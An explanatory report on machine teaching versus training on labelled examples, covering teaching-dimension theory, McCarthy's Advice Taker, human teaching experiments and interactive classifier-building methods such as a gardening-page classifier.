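# Machine teaching and machine training: instructing learners with concepts and rules compared with training them on labelled examples

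## What is the difference between teaching a machine and training it?

Machine training and machine teaching are two ways of getting a computer to do something that nobody has programmed step by step. In machine training, people collect inputs paired with their correct outputs, and an algorithm fits a rule to the pairs. In machine teaching, someone who already has the concept or skill deliberately passes it on, as schools often do, with definitions, explanations, a few chosen demonstrations and a test. Machine learning, the branch of AI that builds systems which improve from data, has mostly used training, partly because until recently few programs could make use of an explanation. Language models take ordinary prose as input, so researchers can now try both methods on the same machine and compare the results.

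*Machine Teaching*, a 2017 position paper from Microsoft Research by Simard, Amershi and colleagues, uses the example of a company that wants software to pick out web pages about gardening. It also describes how a product group usually does such a job. The person who owns the problem collects pages, writes labelling guidelines, and sends a large batch, perhaps 50,000, to outside workers to label. The owner then reviews the labels and may find that the guidelines were wrong or the sample unsuitable, in which case the work starts again. Next, an expert picks an algorithm, engineers adjust the features (the measurable properties of a page that the algorithm uses), and the group deploys the trained classifier on a fraction of live traffic. One pass through this process typically takes weeks.

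Now suppose the owner at first counts pages about botanical gardens as gardening, but later decides that they should not count. Every label on those pages that says "gardening" is now wrong, and somebody has to find and redo them all. The guidelines may well have had a sentence about botanical gardens, but the algorithm received only the labels.

To teach a machine to recognise pages about gardening, a person gives it a definition of the topic. They split gardening into parts, write down that bonsai belongs and botanical gardens do not, add a few borderline pages as examples, and test the result on pages they have held back. If they later change their mind about what belongs, they can make the change with one edit. In 2017, Simard and colleagues could offer only part of this. Their teacher could rearrange sub-concepts freely, but the machine still learned each one from labelled examples.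 A present-day language model can take the whole definition as prose.

Content moderation is a close real-world parallel. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts two kinds of filter for unsafe text. For the traditional kind, staff curate thousands of examples under a written policy and train a classifier on them. The policy is never part of the classifier's input, so the classifier has to learn it from what the unsafe examples have in common. The newer kind is a language model that receives both the policy and the text, and reasons about them to reach a verdict. When the policy changes, staff can edit the document given to the language model, but they have to retrain the traditional classifier. OpenAI reports, without giving a figure, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model that works from the policy, and suggests that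 the extra effort may be worth it for complex risks.

### Fitting a rule to labelled examples

Training on labelled examples is usually called supervised learning. In *The New Associationism*, an essay on what deep learning implies about human learning, Rothschild (2026) explains it with a collection of pictures labelled "cat" or "non-cat". The aim is a process that labels new pictures correctly, not just the ones in the collection. Researchers call success on new inputs generalisation.

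The designer first settles which rules the system is able to represent at all. That set is the hypothesis class. In a neural network, each setting of the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) is one rule in the class. A loss function measures how far a rule's outputs lie from the correct labels, and an algorithm, usually gradient descent, nudges the weights over and over in whatever direction lowers the loss. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write a common version of this in one line:

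$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f_\theta \in H} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ inputs and $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ is the rule that the weights $\theta$ produce, $H$ is the hypothesis class and $L$ is the loss. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has no term for a definition, so the labellers' knowledge of gardening can affect the outcome only through the pairs of $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the designer's knowledge only through the choice of class, loss and penalty.

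That would matter little if the examples settled the rule, but they never do. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a worked case. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. Three observations are in: $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. What is $f(0)$? Almost everyone says 0, on the guess that $f(x)=x$. Yet $19^{16}$ functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and they divide exactly evenly among the 19 possible answers. One of the rivals is

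$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

which agrees with all three observations, because the product vanishes at each of them, and gives $f_2(0)=9$.

A smaller hypothesis class helps, up to a point. If the learner considers only polynomials of degree three or less, it starts with 130,321 rules. Nineteen of these fit the three observations, one for each possible value of $f(0)$, so the learner still knows nothing about that value. If it considers only straight lines, only $f(x)=x$ fits. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that in another class, exactly as small as the straight lines, only $f_2$ fits. Too large a class can lead to overfitting, where a rule matches the examples and fails on everything else, while a small class can underfit because it may contain no rule close to the truth. Learning theory supports choosing a small class but does not specify which one. Ebtekar and colleagues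 argue that past successes cannot justify the choice either, because inferring a good bias from earlier problems is itself a learning problem that lacks the same justification.

Many rules can fit the same finite set of examples, a problem called underdetermination. In the gardening task, if the 50,000 pages include no botanical gardens, a rule that admits them and a rule that excludes them have identical loss. Another 50,000 pages of the same sort would not break the tie, but a sentence telling the learner whether to include botanical gardens would.

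The sentence "Leave out botanical gardens" also has a gap, however. It does not specify what to do with a page advertising a pruning class at a botanical garden, and it is useless to a system that cannot tell what a botanical garden is. An example that Ebtekar and colleagues use for a different purpose applies here. The words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to identify the whole play for a reader who has memorised it or knows where to find a copy. Anyone else needs a longer description, in the worst case the full text. Instructions are likewise short because the recipient already has most of what they refer to.

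### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Language models acquire that background in pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Rothschild counts this as supervised learning in a straightforward sense, with the text rather than a human annotator supplying the labels.

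Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more selective collection. This can improve a model's knowledge of a domain, its style or its ability to follow instructions, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) puts it. In the most common form, each item pairs an instruction with a good response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out the two objectives side by side, and they are nearly the same. Pretraining raises the first quantity below, averaged over the corpus, and fine-tuning raises the second, averaged over the pairs:

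$$\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first loss covers the prediction of every token $x_t$ in a text, given the tokens before it. The second covers only the predictions of the response tokens $y_t$, where $x$ is the instruction. Developers often add a further stage, such as reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a reward for whole responses.

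Prompting does not change a model's weights. A user puts a definition, some examples or both in the text that the model receives, and they affect its output for as long as they are there. Researchers call this working in context. Rothschild separates the slow learning that happens in training from the fast processing that happens when somebody uses the trained network, and counts extended reasoning as fast processing. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call some of this fast processing "learning" and see its role growing. Whichever term is used, a lesson in the weights persists without the model having to read it again but takes more training to undo, while a lesson in the prompt is easy to revise but has to be processed every time. That processing can take considerable compute. OpenAI says that in some launches as much as 16% of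 total compute went to reasoning about safety policies.

### What is given, who chose it, and where it ends up

The content of a lesson, who chose it, and whether it goes into a model's weights or its prompt can vary independently. Although people often speak as if examples go into weights and rules go into prompts, developers can train a model by gradient descent on documents that state a rule, or write a prompt that consists entirely of labelled examples.

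| Gardening lesson | What is given | Who chose it | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of pages, labelled by outside workers | Labelled examples | Chance | Weights |
| Labels for the pages on which the classifier is least certain | Labelled examples | The learner | Weights |
| Two similar pages from either side of the line | Labelled examples | A teacher | Weights |
| Five labelled pages pasted in before the question | Labelled examples | A teacher | Prompt |
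| A written definition with its exclusions | Statements | A teacher | Prompt |
| Further training on documents that explain the definition | Statements | A teacher | Weights |

The question of who chooses the examples is easy to overlook. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between a passive learner, which receives random examples, an active learner, which picks inputs and asks for their labels, and a learner whose examples come from a teacher who already knows the answer. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) describes how people teach. In a game where one player has to convey a hidden rectangle by marking points as inside or outside it, teachers tend to put the inside points near the corners and the outside points just beyond the edge. Order also matters, since a teacher can introduce simple ideas before the harder ones that build on them. A comparison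 of random examples with a carefully written rule therefore varies both the form of instruction and the care taken in preparing it, and some of the rule's advantage may come from that care.

### Three meanings of "machine teaching"

The phrase "machine teaching" has settled on different parts of this picture in different research communities.

Zhu and colleagues use "machine teaching" to mean choosing the best training set. The teacher knows the target rule and the learner's algorithm, and looks for the set of examples that is smallest, or takes the least effort to provide, from which the algorithm will learn the rule. The size of the smallest such set is the basis of a measure called the teaching dimension. In their usual example, a geologist knows how to sort rocks correctly but cannot transmit that knowledge directly to her students, so she chooses which rocks to show them. An attacker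 who slips doctored emails into a spam filter's training data is solving the same mathematical problem.

A teacher in this sense chooses examples to suit a particular learner, and the examples need not be true. Suppose the target is $y=x$ and the learner is ridge regression, a line-fitting method that uses the penalty term shown earlier, here with $\lambda=1$ and a line through the origin. The true example $x=1, y=1$ yields the line $y=x/2$, because the penalty pulls the slope towards zero. The false example $x=1, y=2$ yields $y=x$. A teacher who does not know $\lambda$ cannot be sure of producing the target with any finite set of examples. The sentence "the output equals the input" does not have to be adjusted to the learner in quite this way, although the learner must be able to use it.

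Simard and colleagues use "machine teaching" differently, to mean a discipline that aims to make the human teacher more productive, whereas they define machine-learning research as work on improving the learner. The teacher may be an expert in a subject such as gardening who knows nothing about algorithms, and can supply labels, features, sub-concepts and relations between concepts. Simard and colleagues regard reliance on huge sets of input-output pairs as a kind of behaviourism. They grant that it has worked impressively where labels are plentiful, but expect it to struggle where labels are scarce or rare cases matter. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) draws on this tradition for language models. Users explain why an output is wrong, and their reasons are used to revise the prompt and improve the test set.

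The third meaning is the everyday one, instruction in language. The teacher tells the learner what the concept is, what it excludes and perhaps why, and uses examples to illustrate the explanation. This kind of teaching is the main contrast with machine training in the rest of this report. It is the oldest of the three in AI, and for a long time it was the least successful.

### The Advice Taker and learning by being told

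In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, whose users would improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of its internal workings. The program would store these statements as sentences in a formal logic, deduce their immediate consequences, and act whenever a deduction ended in a command.

McCarthy wanted this because the learning programs of the day were limited. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to various factors in a position, which is a simple form of training. But McCarthy thought that no existing or proposed scheme could discover an abstraction like the principle of the opposition in checkers, and that the only known way to express such an abstraction was in language. He concluded that before a program can learn something "it must first be capable of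 being told it".

The paper also compares imperative and declarative instructions. Programmers mostly give computers imperatives, which run fast and assume no prior knowledge. People mostly instruct one another in declaratives, which describe the situation and leave the recipient to work out what to do. McCarthy wrote that declaratives can draw on what the recipient already knows, that they have logical consequences beyond what the speaker spelled out, and that their order matters less, which makes it easy to add afterthoughts, as when the owner remembers botanical gardens a week late.

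In the discussion printed with McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and attacked its weakest point. In McCarthy's example, the program deduces from a short list of premises that someone at a desk who wants to reach the airport should walk to the car. Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would find the few relevant ones, and why the person shouldn't call a taxi or cancel the flight instead. McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model, but maintained that the simple one already raised the conceptual difficulties. Bar-Hillel was right on at least one point, because when a machine is told something, applying the right knowledge to the sentence is harder than taking it in.

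Language models got past much of that obstacle by reversing McCarthy's order. He planned to build a program that could be told things, and then perhaps to tell it how to learn from experience. Pretraining starts with the experience and produces an ability to use instructions, which further training improves. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the model gets several written policies at once and scores only if its verdict is right under all of them. The larger policy-following model reached 46.3%, against 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI had fine-tuned it. For the internal tool that came before it, OpenAI had begun by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgements about how a policy applied, thus using labelled judgements to train a model to work without labels.

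Even if telling and training are this entangled in the machinery, they may differ in how the learner's conclusions are justified. In *From a Neural-Symbolic Means to the Inductive-Instructional End*, Michael (2026) argues that inductive learning rests on the learner's own experience, and further experience can overturn it, while instructional learning rests on deference to another agent. A learner restricted to induction has to rediscover what others already know and has no principled way to accept an exception. A learner restricted to instruction has no independent way to ground or correct what it is told. Michael wants systems that learn both ways and stay coherent when the two conflict, and lists how much weight an instruction should have against experience as an open problem.

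This distinction differs from the one between examples and statements. Michael counts demonstrations and corrections as instruction because another agent communicates them. By the same reasoning, even a label is partly testimony, since a classifier fitted to 50,000 outsourced labels has learned from the workers' judgment of every page. Still, sorting by format misses the question of which source has authority. If the written definition excludes botanical gardens but the labelled pages include them, somebody has to decide which to follow, because the conflict can't be resolved from the definition and labels alone.

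The computer scientist Leslie Valiant combines the two kinds of learning in a single capacity he calls educability. He told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that educability, more than intelligence, allowed humans to create civilisations. Its three aspects are learning from experience, chaining together what one has learned, and taking in knowledge from instruction. The gardening task needs all three. A learner recognises a page about bonsai from experience, knows from instruction that bonsai counts as gardening, and chains the two together to put the page in the right pile.

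## How many examples does a learner need, and how many can a teacher save?

The number of labelled examples a learner needs depends heavily on who picks them. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple learning problem. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Those below a certain cut-off are negative and the rest are positive. The learner has to locate the cut-off to within an error $e$.

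Suppose a learner has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within $e = 0.01$, and the cut-off is at 0.3. If the examples arrive at random, $n$ of them lie about $1/n$ apart, and the learner can tell only that the cut-off falls between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. It therefore needs about $1/e$ examples, or 100. A learner that picks its own inputs can ask about 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, halving the interval with each answer. That takes about $\log_2(1/e)$ questions, so seven are enough here. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples, 0.295 labelled negative and 0.305 labelled positive.

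The gap widens as the allowed error shrinks. For an error $e$ of 0.0001, *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (Cao and Tsang, 2021) gives a requirement of 10,000 random examples, about 13 questions from the learner, or still just two examples from the teacher. The teacher has to write each input to more decimal places as the error shrinks, so the information passed to the learner grows with $\log(1/e)$ even though the number of labels doesn't.

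A teacher who could write 0.3 may instead have to give the examples 0.295 and 0.305, because some learners accept only examples. Zhu and colleagues also describe teachers who know exactly what they want but have no formula for it. For example, someone who needs certain information extracted from web pages can point to good instances of it but couldn't write down the model that would find them.

### The teaching dimension

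Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned the teacher's count into a general measure. Take a class of rules $C$. A teaching set for a rule $c$ is a set of correctly labelled examples that $c$ fits and no other rule in $C$ fits. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule needs the most examples:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

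Here $\mathcal{T}(c)$ is the collection of all teaching sets for $c$. Only one rule in $C$ is consistent with a given teaching set, so the set works on any learner that considers just the rules in $C$ and never contradicts its examples. The learner must identify the rule exactly, whereas the cut-off problem allows a tolerance of $e$. No finite set of examples can determine a cut-off exactly on a continuous line, but on a grid of evenly spaced points, two neighbouring examples can, one on each side of the cut-off.

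Goldman and Kearns get a teaching dimension of six for a rectangle on a grid, however fine the grid. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples and a point just outside each of the four sides as a negative example. For rules that require several yes-or-no features at once, the teaching dimension is $r+2$, where $r$ is the number of required features, or $r+1$ if the rule requires all the features. The teacher first shows two positive examples that agree only on the required features, which proves that the other features are irrelevant. The teacher then shows one negative example for each required feature, made by changing only that feature in a positive example.

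A teacher can save a learner many examples when positive cases are rare. If there are 16 features and the rule requires eight of them, a teacher needs ten examples. A learner drawing inputs uniformly at random would need 256 draws on average to get one positive example.

Finding the smallest teaching set can be computationally hard. Each example eliminates some of the rival rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the set-covering problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method solves every case. A greedy teacher, who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals, finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

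### Are easily learned rules also easy to teach?

Researchers usually measure how many random examples a class of rules requires by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label a single number either way, but no cut-off labels the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative.

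Goldman and Kearns show that a class can be easy to learn from random examples but take many examples to teach. In a small version of their construction, there are 100 objects and 101 rules. One rule counts every object as positive, and each of the others leaves out exactly one object. The VC dimension is 1, because no rule makes two objects negative. But to teach the rule "every object", a teacher has to show all 100, since each example eliminates only the rule that leaves out that object. They also build a class in which one example identifies any rule, although the VC dimension is as high as a class of that size allows.

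The 100 examples seem excessive. A pupil who trusted the teacher would see one positive example and reason that if there were an exception, the teacher would have shown it. Later versions of the theory allow for this, including the recursive version, which *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) explains. This version removes the rules with the smallest teaching sets from the class, then removes the rules that are easiest to teach among those left, and so on until none remain. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples needed to teach a rule in any round. In the class of 101 rules, each rule with an exception needs only one example, its exception. Once those rules are removed, "every object" is the only rule left and needs no examples, so the figure drops from 100 to 1.

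Preference-based teaching extends the same idea. The teacher and learner share a ranking of the rules, and the examples only have to exclude the rules ranked above the target. According to Zhu and colleagues, preference-based teaching never needs more examples than recursive teaching.

The VC dimension does limit how many examples recursive teaching needs. Hu and colleagues proved that a class with VC dimension $d$ has a recursive teaching dimension of at most $39.3752d^2 - 3.6330d$. It is an open problem whether some fixed multiple of $d$ would be enough, and the worst classes they knew of needed five thirds of $d$. The bound is loose for small $d$. At $d=2$ it allows about 150 examples, while the true worst case is between three and six.

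An AI system at Google has recently made progress on a related problem called sample compression, in which one party keeps only a few examples from a labelled sample and a second party uses them to recover all the other labels. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents the system's proof that on the order of $d^2\log^2 d$ examples, plus a short string of bits, are always enough. The best previous bound for all classes grew exponentially with $d$. The proof does not settle the question about teaching, because a teacher can choose from all possible inputs and can tailor the ranking of rules to the class.

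### Eight objects and the length of a name

A teacher can also state the rule instead of giving examples. A set of eight objects, each large or small, red or blue, and square or round, is enough to compare the two methods. A later section discusses psychologists' experiments with the same kind of set.

Suppose first that the learner knows the rule concerns a single feature. There are six such rules: large, small, red, blue, square and round. A teacher can teach "red" with two examples, a large red square and a small red circle, both labelled positive. The first example leaves large, red and square as candidates, and the second eliminates large and square. One example is never enough, because it always leaves three candidates.

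If any rule is possible, each of the eight objects can be in or out, which makes $2^8 = 256$ rules. After seven labels, two rules still fit, one with the eighth object and one without it, so even an ideal teacher has to show all eight.

Stating a rule means picking it out from the rules that the two parties have in mind. The number of bits this takes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, which is about 2.6 for the six rules and 8 for the 256.

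| | Six single-feature rules | All 256 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from a teacher | 2 | 8 |
| Random examples, on average (repeats allowed) | about 3.7 | about 21.7 |
| Bits needed to name a rule | about 2.6 | 8 |

With the six rules, a name saves more than the count of two examples suggests. A name takes three bits, while the two examples take about eight, because each needs three bits to pick one of eight objects and another for its label. With all 256 rules, a name has no advantage. It takes eight bits, as do eight labels in an agreed order, and a sentence that describes an arbitrary rule amounts to a list of the objects that belong.

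A better language could help with only some of the rules. There are eight three-bit names, so at most eight of the 256 rules can have one, and giving some rules short names means giving others longer ones. "Red" is short because English speakers have often needed the word. A statement therefore saves effort when the teacher and learner already share short names for the rules that come up.

Recursive teaching also needs at most as many examples as there are bits in a rule's name. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) gives a halving argument for this. At each step, the teacher chooses an object on which the remaining rules disagree and keeps the smaller group of rules that agree on its label. This removes at least half of the rules, so after at most $\log_2|C|$ objects only one is left, and those objects are its teaching set. The same argument then applies to the rest of the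 class. But an example usually takes more than one bit to send, so sending the examples can still take more bits than sending the name.

Teaching by example also depends on shared background. The large red square and the small red circle teach "red" only to a learner that considers no rules beyond the six. If the learner considers all 256, 64 rules still fit both examples, including "everything except the large blue circle".

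### What the teacher has to know about the learner

A teaching set in Goldman and Kearns's sense works on any learner that sticks to the class and agrees with its examples. Practical algorithms often do neither exactly, so Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as an optimisation problem that contains the learner's algorithm:

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta} \; \lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 + \eta \lVert D \rVert_0$$

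$$\text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(x,y,\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The second line is the training formula from the previous section, with $\hat\theta$ for the learner's weights after training on the set $D$. In the first line, the teacher minimizes the distance between those weights and the target $\theta^*$, plus $\eta$ times the number of examples, $\lVert D \rVert_0$. Goldman and Kearns's measure is the special case in which the teacher requires the exact rule, however many examples that takes.

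The false example from the previous section, $x=1, y=2$, teaches the line $y=x$ only to a learner with $\lambda=1$. If the learner has $\lambda=2$, the same example produces a slope of 2/3. Zhu and colleagues suggest two remedies. A learner that knows which $\lambda$ the teacher assumed can translate the example into $x=1, y=3$, which gives the right slope. Or the teacher can occasionally ask the learner for a prediction and estimate $\lambda$ from the answers. In general, no single training set can teach several different learners perfectly.

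Large neural networks make this harder still. Cao and Tsang point out that when a learner has a huge number of weights, or the teacher can't see them, the teacher can't usefully measure the learner's distance from the target. Their method instead halves the full data set repeatedly to produce a smaller one that stands in for it. The method no longer uses knowledge of how the particular learner will respond, which gave the teacher much of its advantage.

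### Private codes

Teacher and learner can also cooperate too closely. They could number the six rules and the eight objects beforehand and agree that object 3, for example, stands for rule 3, whatever its label. One example would then be enough to teach any of the rules. But the example need not have anything to do with the rule, and anyone who didn't know the numbering would learn nothing from it.

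Goldman and Kearns exclude such schemes by requiring that a teaching set work on every consistent learner. Later models allow more cooperation but are still designed to exclude codes. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, study one called non-clashing teaching, in which no two rules may both fit the combined set of examples that the teacher would use for them. It needs the fewest examples of any model that presents all its examples at once and meets the standard condition against collusion. It is still unknown whether it ever needs more examples than the VC dimension. Khazaliya and Kuske prove that it doesn't when each rule picks out a point and its neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, a case in which two examples are always enough.

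*Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026) cites recent arguments that the condition banning codes is not natural in some applications. If two machines only have to exchange rules with each other, a code that nobody else can read may be adequate, but it is a poor way to teach a person or a machine that hasn't agreed on the code.

Neural networks can develop such codes without anyone planning them. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018) describes a game in which a teacher network picks examples and a student network guesses the concept. When researchers train both networks together, the pair can settle on examples that make no sense to people. Pictures of llamas and motorcycles might stand for "dog", or two apparently random dots might encode the exact dimensions of a rectangle.

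To fix this, the researchers trained the networks one after the other. The student first learned from random examples by ordinary supervised learning, which tied its guesses to the concepts. The teacher then tried out examples on the student and chose the smallest set that produced the right guess. For "red", it chose a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, the same strategy as in the eight-object case. People recruited online guessed the concept more often from the teacher network's examples than from random ones. This is encouraging, though the concepts had obvious features for the networks and the people to agree on.

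### Do people choose good examples?

All the savings so far depend on the teacher choosing examples well. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, asked 160 people online to teach a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. The faces had eight or 16 features with two possible values each. A face counted as "angry", for example, if its eyebrows had raised outer ends and its mouth turned down, whatever its other features. Four examples are enough to teach this rule, according to the $r+2$ formula. The robot kept track of every rule that still fitted its examples, and it answered "not sure" unless all those rules gave the same answer.

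Half of the 160 participants got no advice on how to teach, although they knew there was a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples. Only 17 of these 80 gave the robot enough examples to identify the concept, and just one did so with the smallest possible set. The other 80 were given the optimal procedure in plain instructions. They were told to show an angry face, then another with every irrelevant feature reversed, and then to change the relevant features one at a time. Of these, 41 succeeded, 17 of them with the smallest possible set. By the point where an ideal teacher would have finished, the robot classified 82% of all possible faces correctly in the guided group and 39% in the unguided group.

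Guidance helped a lot, but nearly half of the guided teachers still failed, even with the procedure in front of them. Many didn't notice, as 57 of the 80 reported no trouble following the steps, more than three times the number who followed them perfectly. The awkward part was putting each feature back before changing the next. Teachers came closer to the ideal when the faces had eight features than when they had 16. In a follow-up, Cakmak and Thomaz tried looser advice, which was to make the angry faces as varied as possible and the others almost angry. This worked better than no advice but less well than the step-by-step version, partly because people weren't sure how many faces to show or when to stop.

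In the rectangle game from the previous section, people tended to choose useful points, so these results don't mean that people are bad teachers in general. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that human teaching suits human learners, and that a robot that eliminates rules one by one learns differently. Eighteen of the unguided participants also described at least part of the optimal strategy in their own words. Everyone in the experiment had the rule in words from the start, because the instructions described the face and the screen highlighted the features that mattered. They had to turn that short description into a series of faces only because the robot could not process a verbal description.

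### Choosing demonstrations for a block-building robot

Careful selection also helps on a more complicated task. Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, had a program learn how a simulated robot should build towers of blocks on a three-by-three grid. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The program had to work out which material belongs on each level, what counts as a tower, and where towers may stand.

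The learner needed an average of 243 demonstrations, sampled from a generated collection, to get all the rules exactly right and complete every test task. Borys and Stepanova then picked demonstrations by hand so that each would rule out more possibilities, and 77 were enough.

| What the program had to learn | Sampled demonstrations | Hand-picked demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Which material goes on which level | 40 | 13 |
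| What counts as a tower | 166 | 50 |
| Where towers may stand | 37 | 14 |
| Total | 243 | 77 |

This is a saving of about two thirds, and it is fairly even across the three rules. It's much smaller than the drop from 100 to two in the cut-off problem, where most of the random examples were needed for precision that a rule about block materials doesn't require. A "demonstration" here is a single positive or negative entry in the program's input, and watching one tower go up can supply entries for all three rules. In both cases, somebody would therefore have to build fewer towers than the total number of demonstrations.

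The people who selected the examples had written the correct rules themselves, so they were close to the theory's ideal teacher. They had also given the program help before it saw any examples, including the vocabulary for its rules, the order in which to learn them, and limits on the form each could take. Without tight limits, the search for rules can take too long or fail. Much of the teaching in this experiment was in the design of the hypothesis class, which is work that the count of demonstrations doesn't include.

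Borys and Stepanova also taught the program one fact by stating it. They left wooden blocks out of the training tasks and wrote the rule that wood goes on the fourth level directly into the program's background knowledge. The test tasks called for a tower of four blocks, though no training task had gone above three. The program had learned a general definition of a tower from the demonstrations, in which each block must suit its level and the blocks above it must form a tower starting one level up. This definition and the stated rule about wood were enough to build the taller tower.

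## How does a person teach a classifier with concepts, features and tests?

The people who hand-picked the block-building demonstrations also chose the vocabulary for the program's rules. In the method that Simard and colleagues propose, the teacher chooses both the examples and what the learner can detect in them.

### One round of teaching

The teacher starts with a concept, such as "gardening page". Teachers can't normally write a concept as a program, but they can often identify its parts. Each part, such as bonsai or botanical gardens, becomes a sub-concept with its own small classifier and labelled examples. The gardening classifier takes the outputs of these small classifiers as inputs.

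Next, the teacher filters a large unlabelled collection for useful examples. Simard and colleagues describe someone building a recipe classifier who searches for "source of proteins" and finds recipes for insects. The teacher can also combine a search with the classifier's own scores, for instance to find pages about nutrition and protein that it rates as unlikely to be recipes. Random sampling would seldom find such rare groups. Simard and colleagues also expect little help from sampling the pages on which the classifier is least certain, and a classifier can be confidently wrong about a whole group.

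The teacher labels the new page and retrains the classifier. If it now fits all its training labels, the teacher looks for another mistake outside the training set. If it can't fit them, one of the labels may be wrong, and the teacher corrects it. If the labels are correct, the problem is what Simard and colleagues call feature blindness. Suppose the learner only counts the words "garden", "plant" and "flower". A page about growing roses and a page about visiting a botanical garden could have identical counts, and the learner couldn't tell them apart however many labels it had. The teacher has to add a feature, such as a count of words like "tickets" and "admission". Engineers supply the template for this kind of feature in advance, and the teacher fills in the words.

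Sometimes the features are adequate but the learner can't combine them. Let $A$ and $B$ be two yes-or-no features, with values 1 and 0, and suppose the concept is "exactly one of them". Logistic regression, a common simple classifier, adds up weighted features and predicts yes if the total $w_A A + w_B B + b$ is positive. To represent this concept, it would need $w_A + b$ and $w_B + b$ to be positive, and $b$ and $w_A + w_B + b$ to be negative. That is impossible because the first two totals and the last two both add up to $w_A + w_B + 2b$. If the teacher first trains a sub-concept for "both $A$ and $B$" and adds its output as a third feature, the total $A + B - 2(A \wedge B) - 0.5$ is positive only when exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1.

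*Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (2016) describes a version of this approach called error-driven featuring, in which the teacher prefers to add a feature only to fix an error on the training set. The hypothesis class starts small and grows only as needed, so Simard and colleagues think the usual penalty on large weights is unnecessary. They also trust a teacher's sense of which features are meaningful. The word "the" might separate the training pages better than the word "recipe", but a person can tell that "recipe" is the one that will still work on new pages.

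It is less clear when the teacher should stop. Simard and colleagues leave open how to find errors efficiently and how to decide that a classifier is good enough. They suggest pausing when the time or money runs out. This gap is serious because the teacher picked the labelled pages for being unusual, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary traffic.

### The learning algorithm as a compiler

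Simard and colleagues regard all this as a form of programming. A compiler translates human-readable code into machine instructions. In their analogy, the teacher's labels, features and sub-concepts are the source code, and the learning algorithm compiles them into a model's weights. The teacher should be able to switch algorithms without learning a new way to teach, though the new algorithm may need some more teaching. They accept that an expert who tunes an algorithm by hand will always get better performance, just as hand-written machine code can outperform compiled code.

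For this to work, the system has to meet three requirements, each of which lets the teacher repair a different kind of error.

| Requirement | Error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher can express any meaningful difference between two examples as a feature | Two different pages look the same to the learner | Add the missing feature |
| The hypothesis class gets richer, as measured by its VC dimension, as the number of features grows | No rule in the class is close enough to the concept | Add features, including sub-concepts |
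| With enough labels, the algorithm approaches the best rule in the class | The class has a good rule, but the learner has settled on another | Add labels |

The word "meaningful" in the first requirement rules out features such as a hash, a scrambled code computed from a page's text. A hash can distinguish almost any two pages, but it gives the learner nothing to generalise from.

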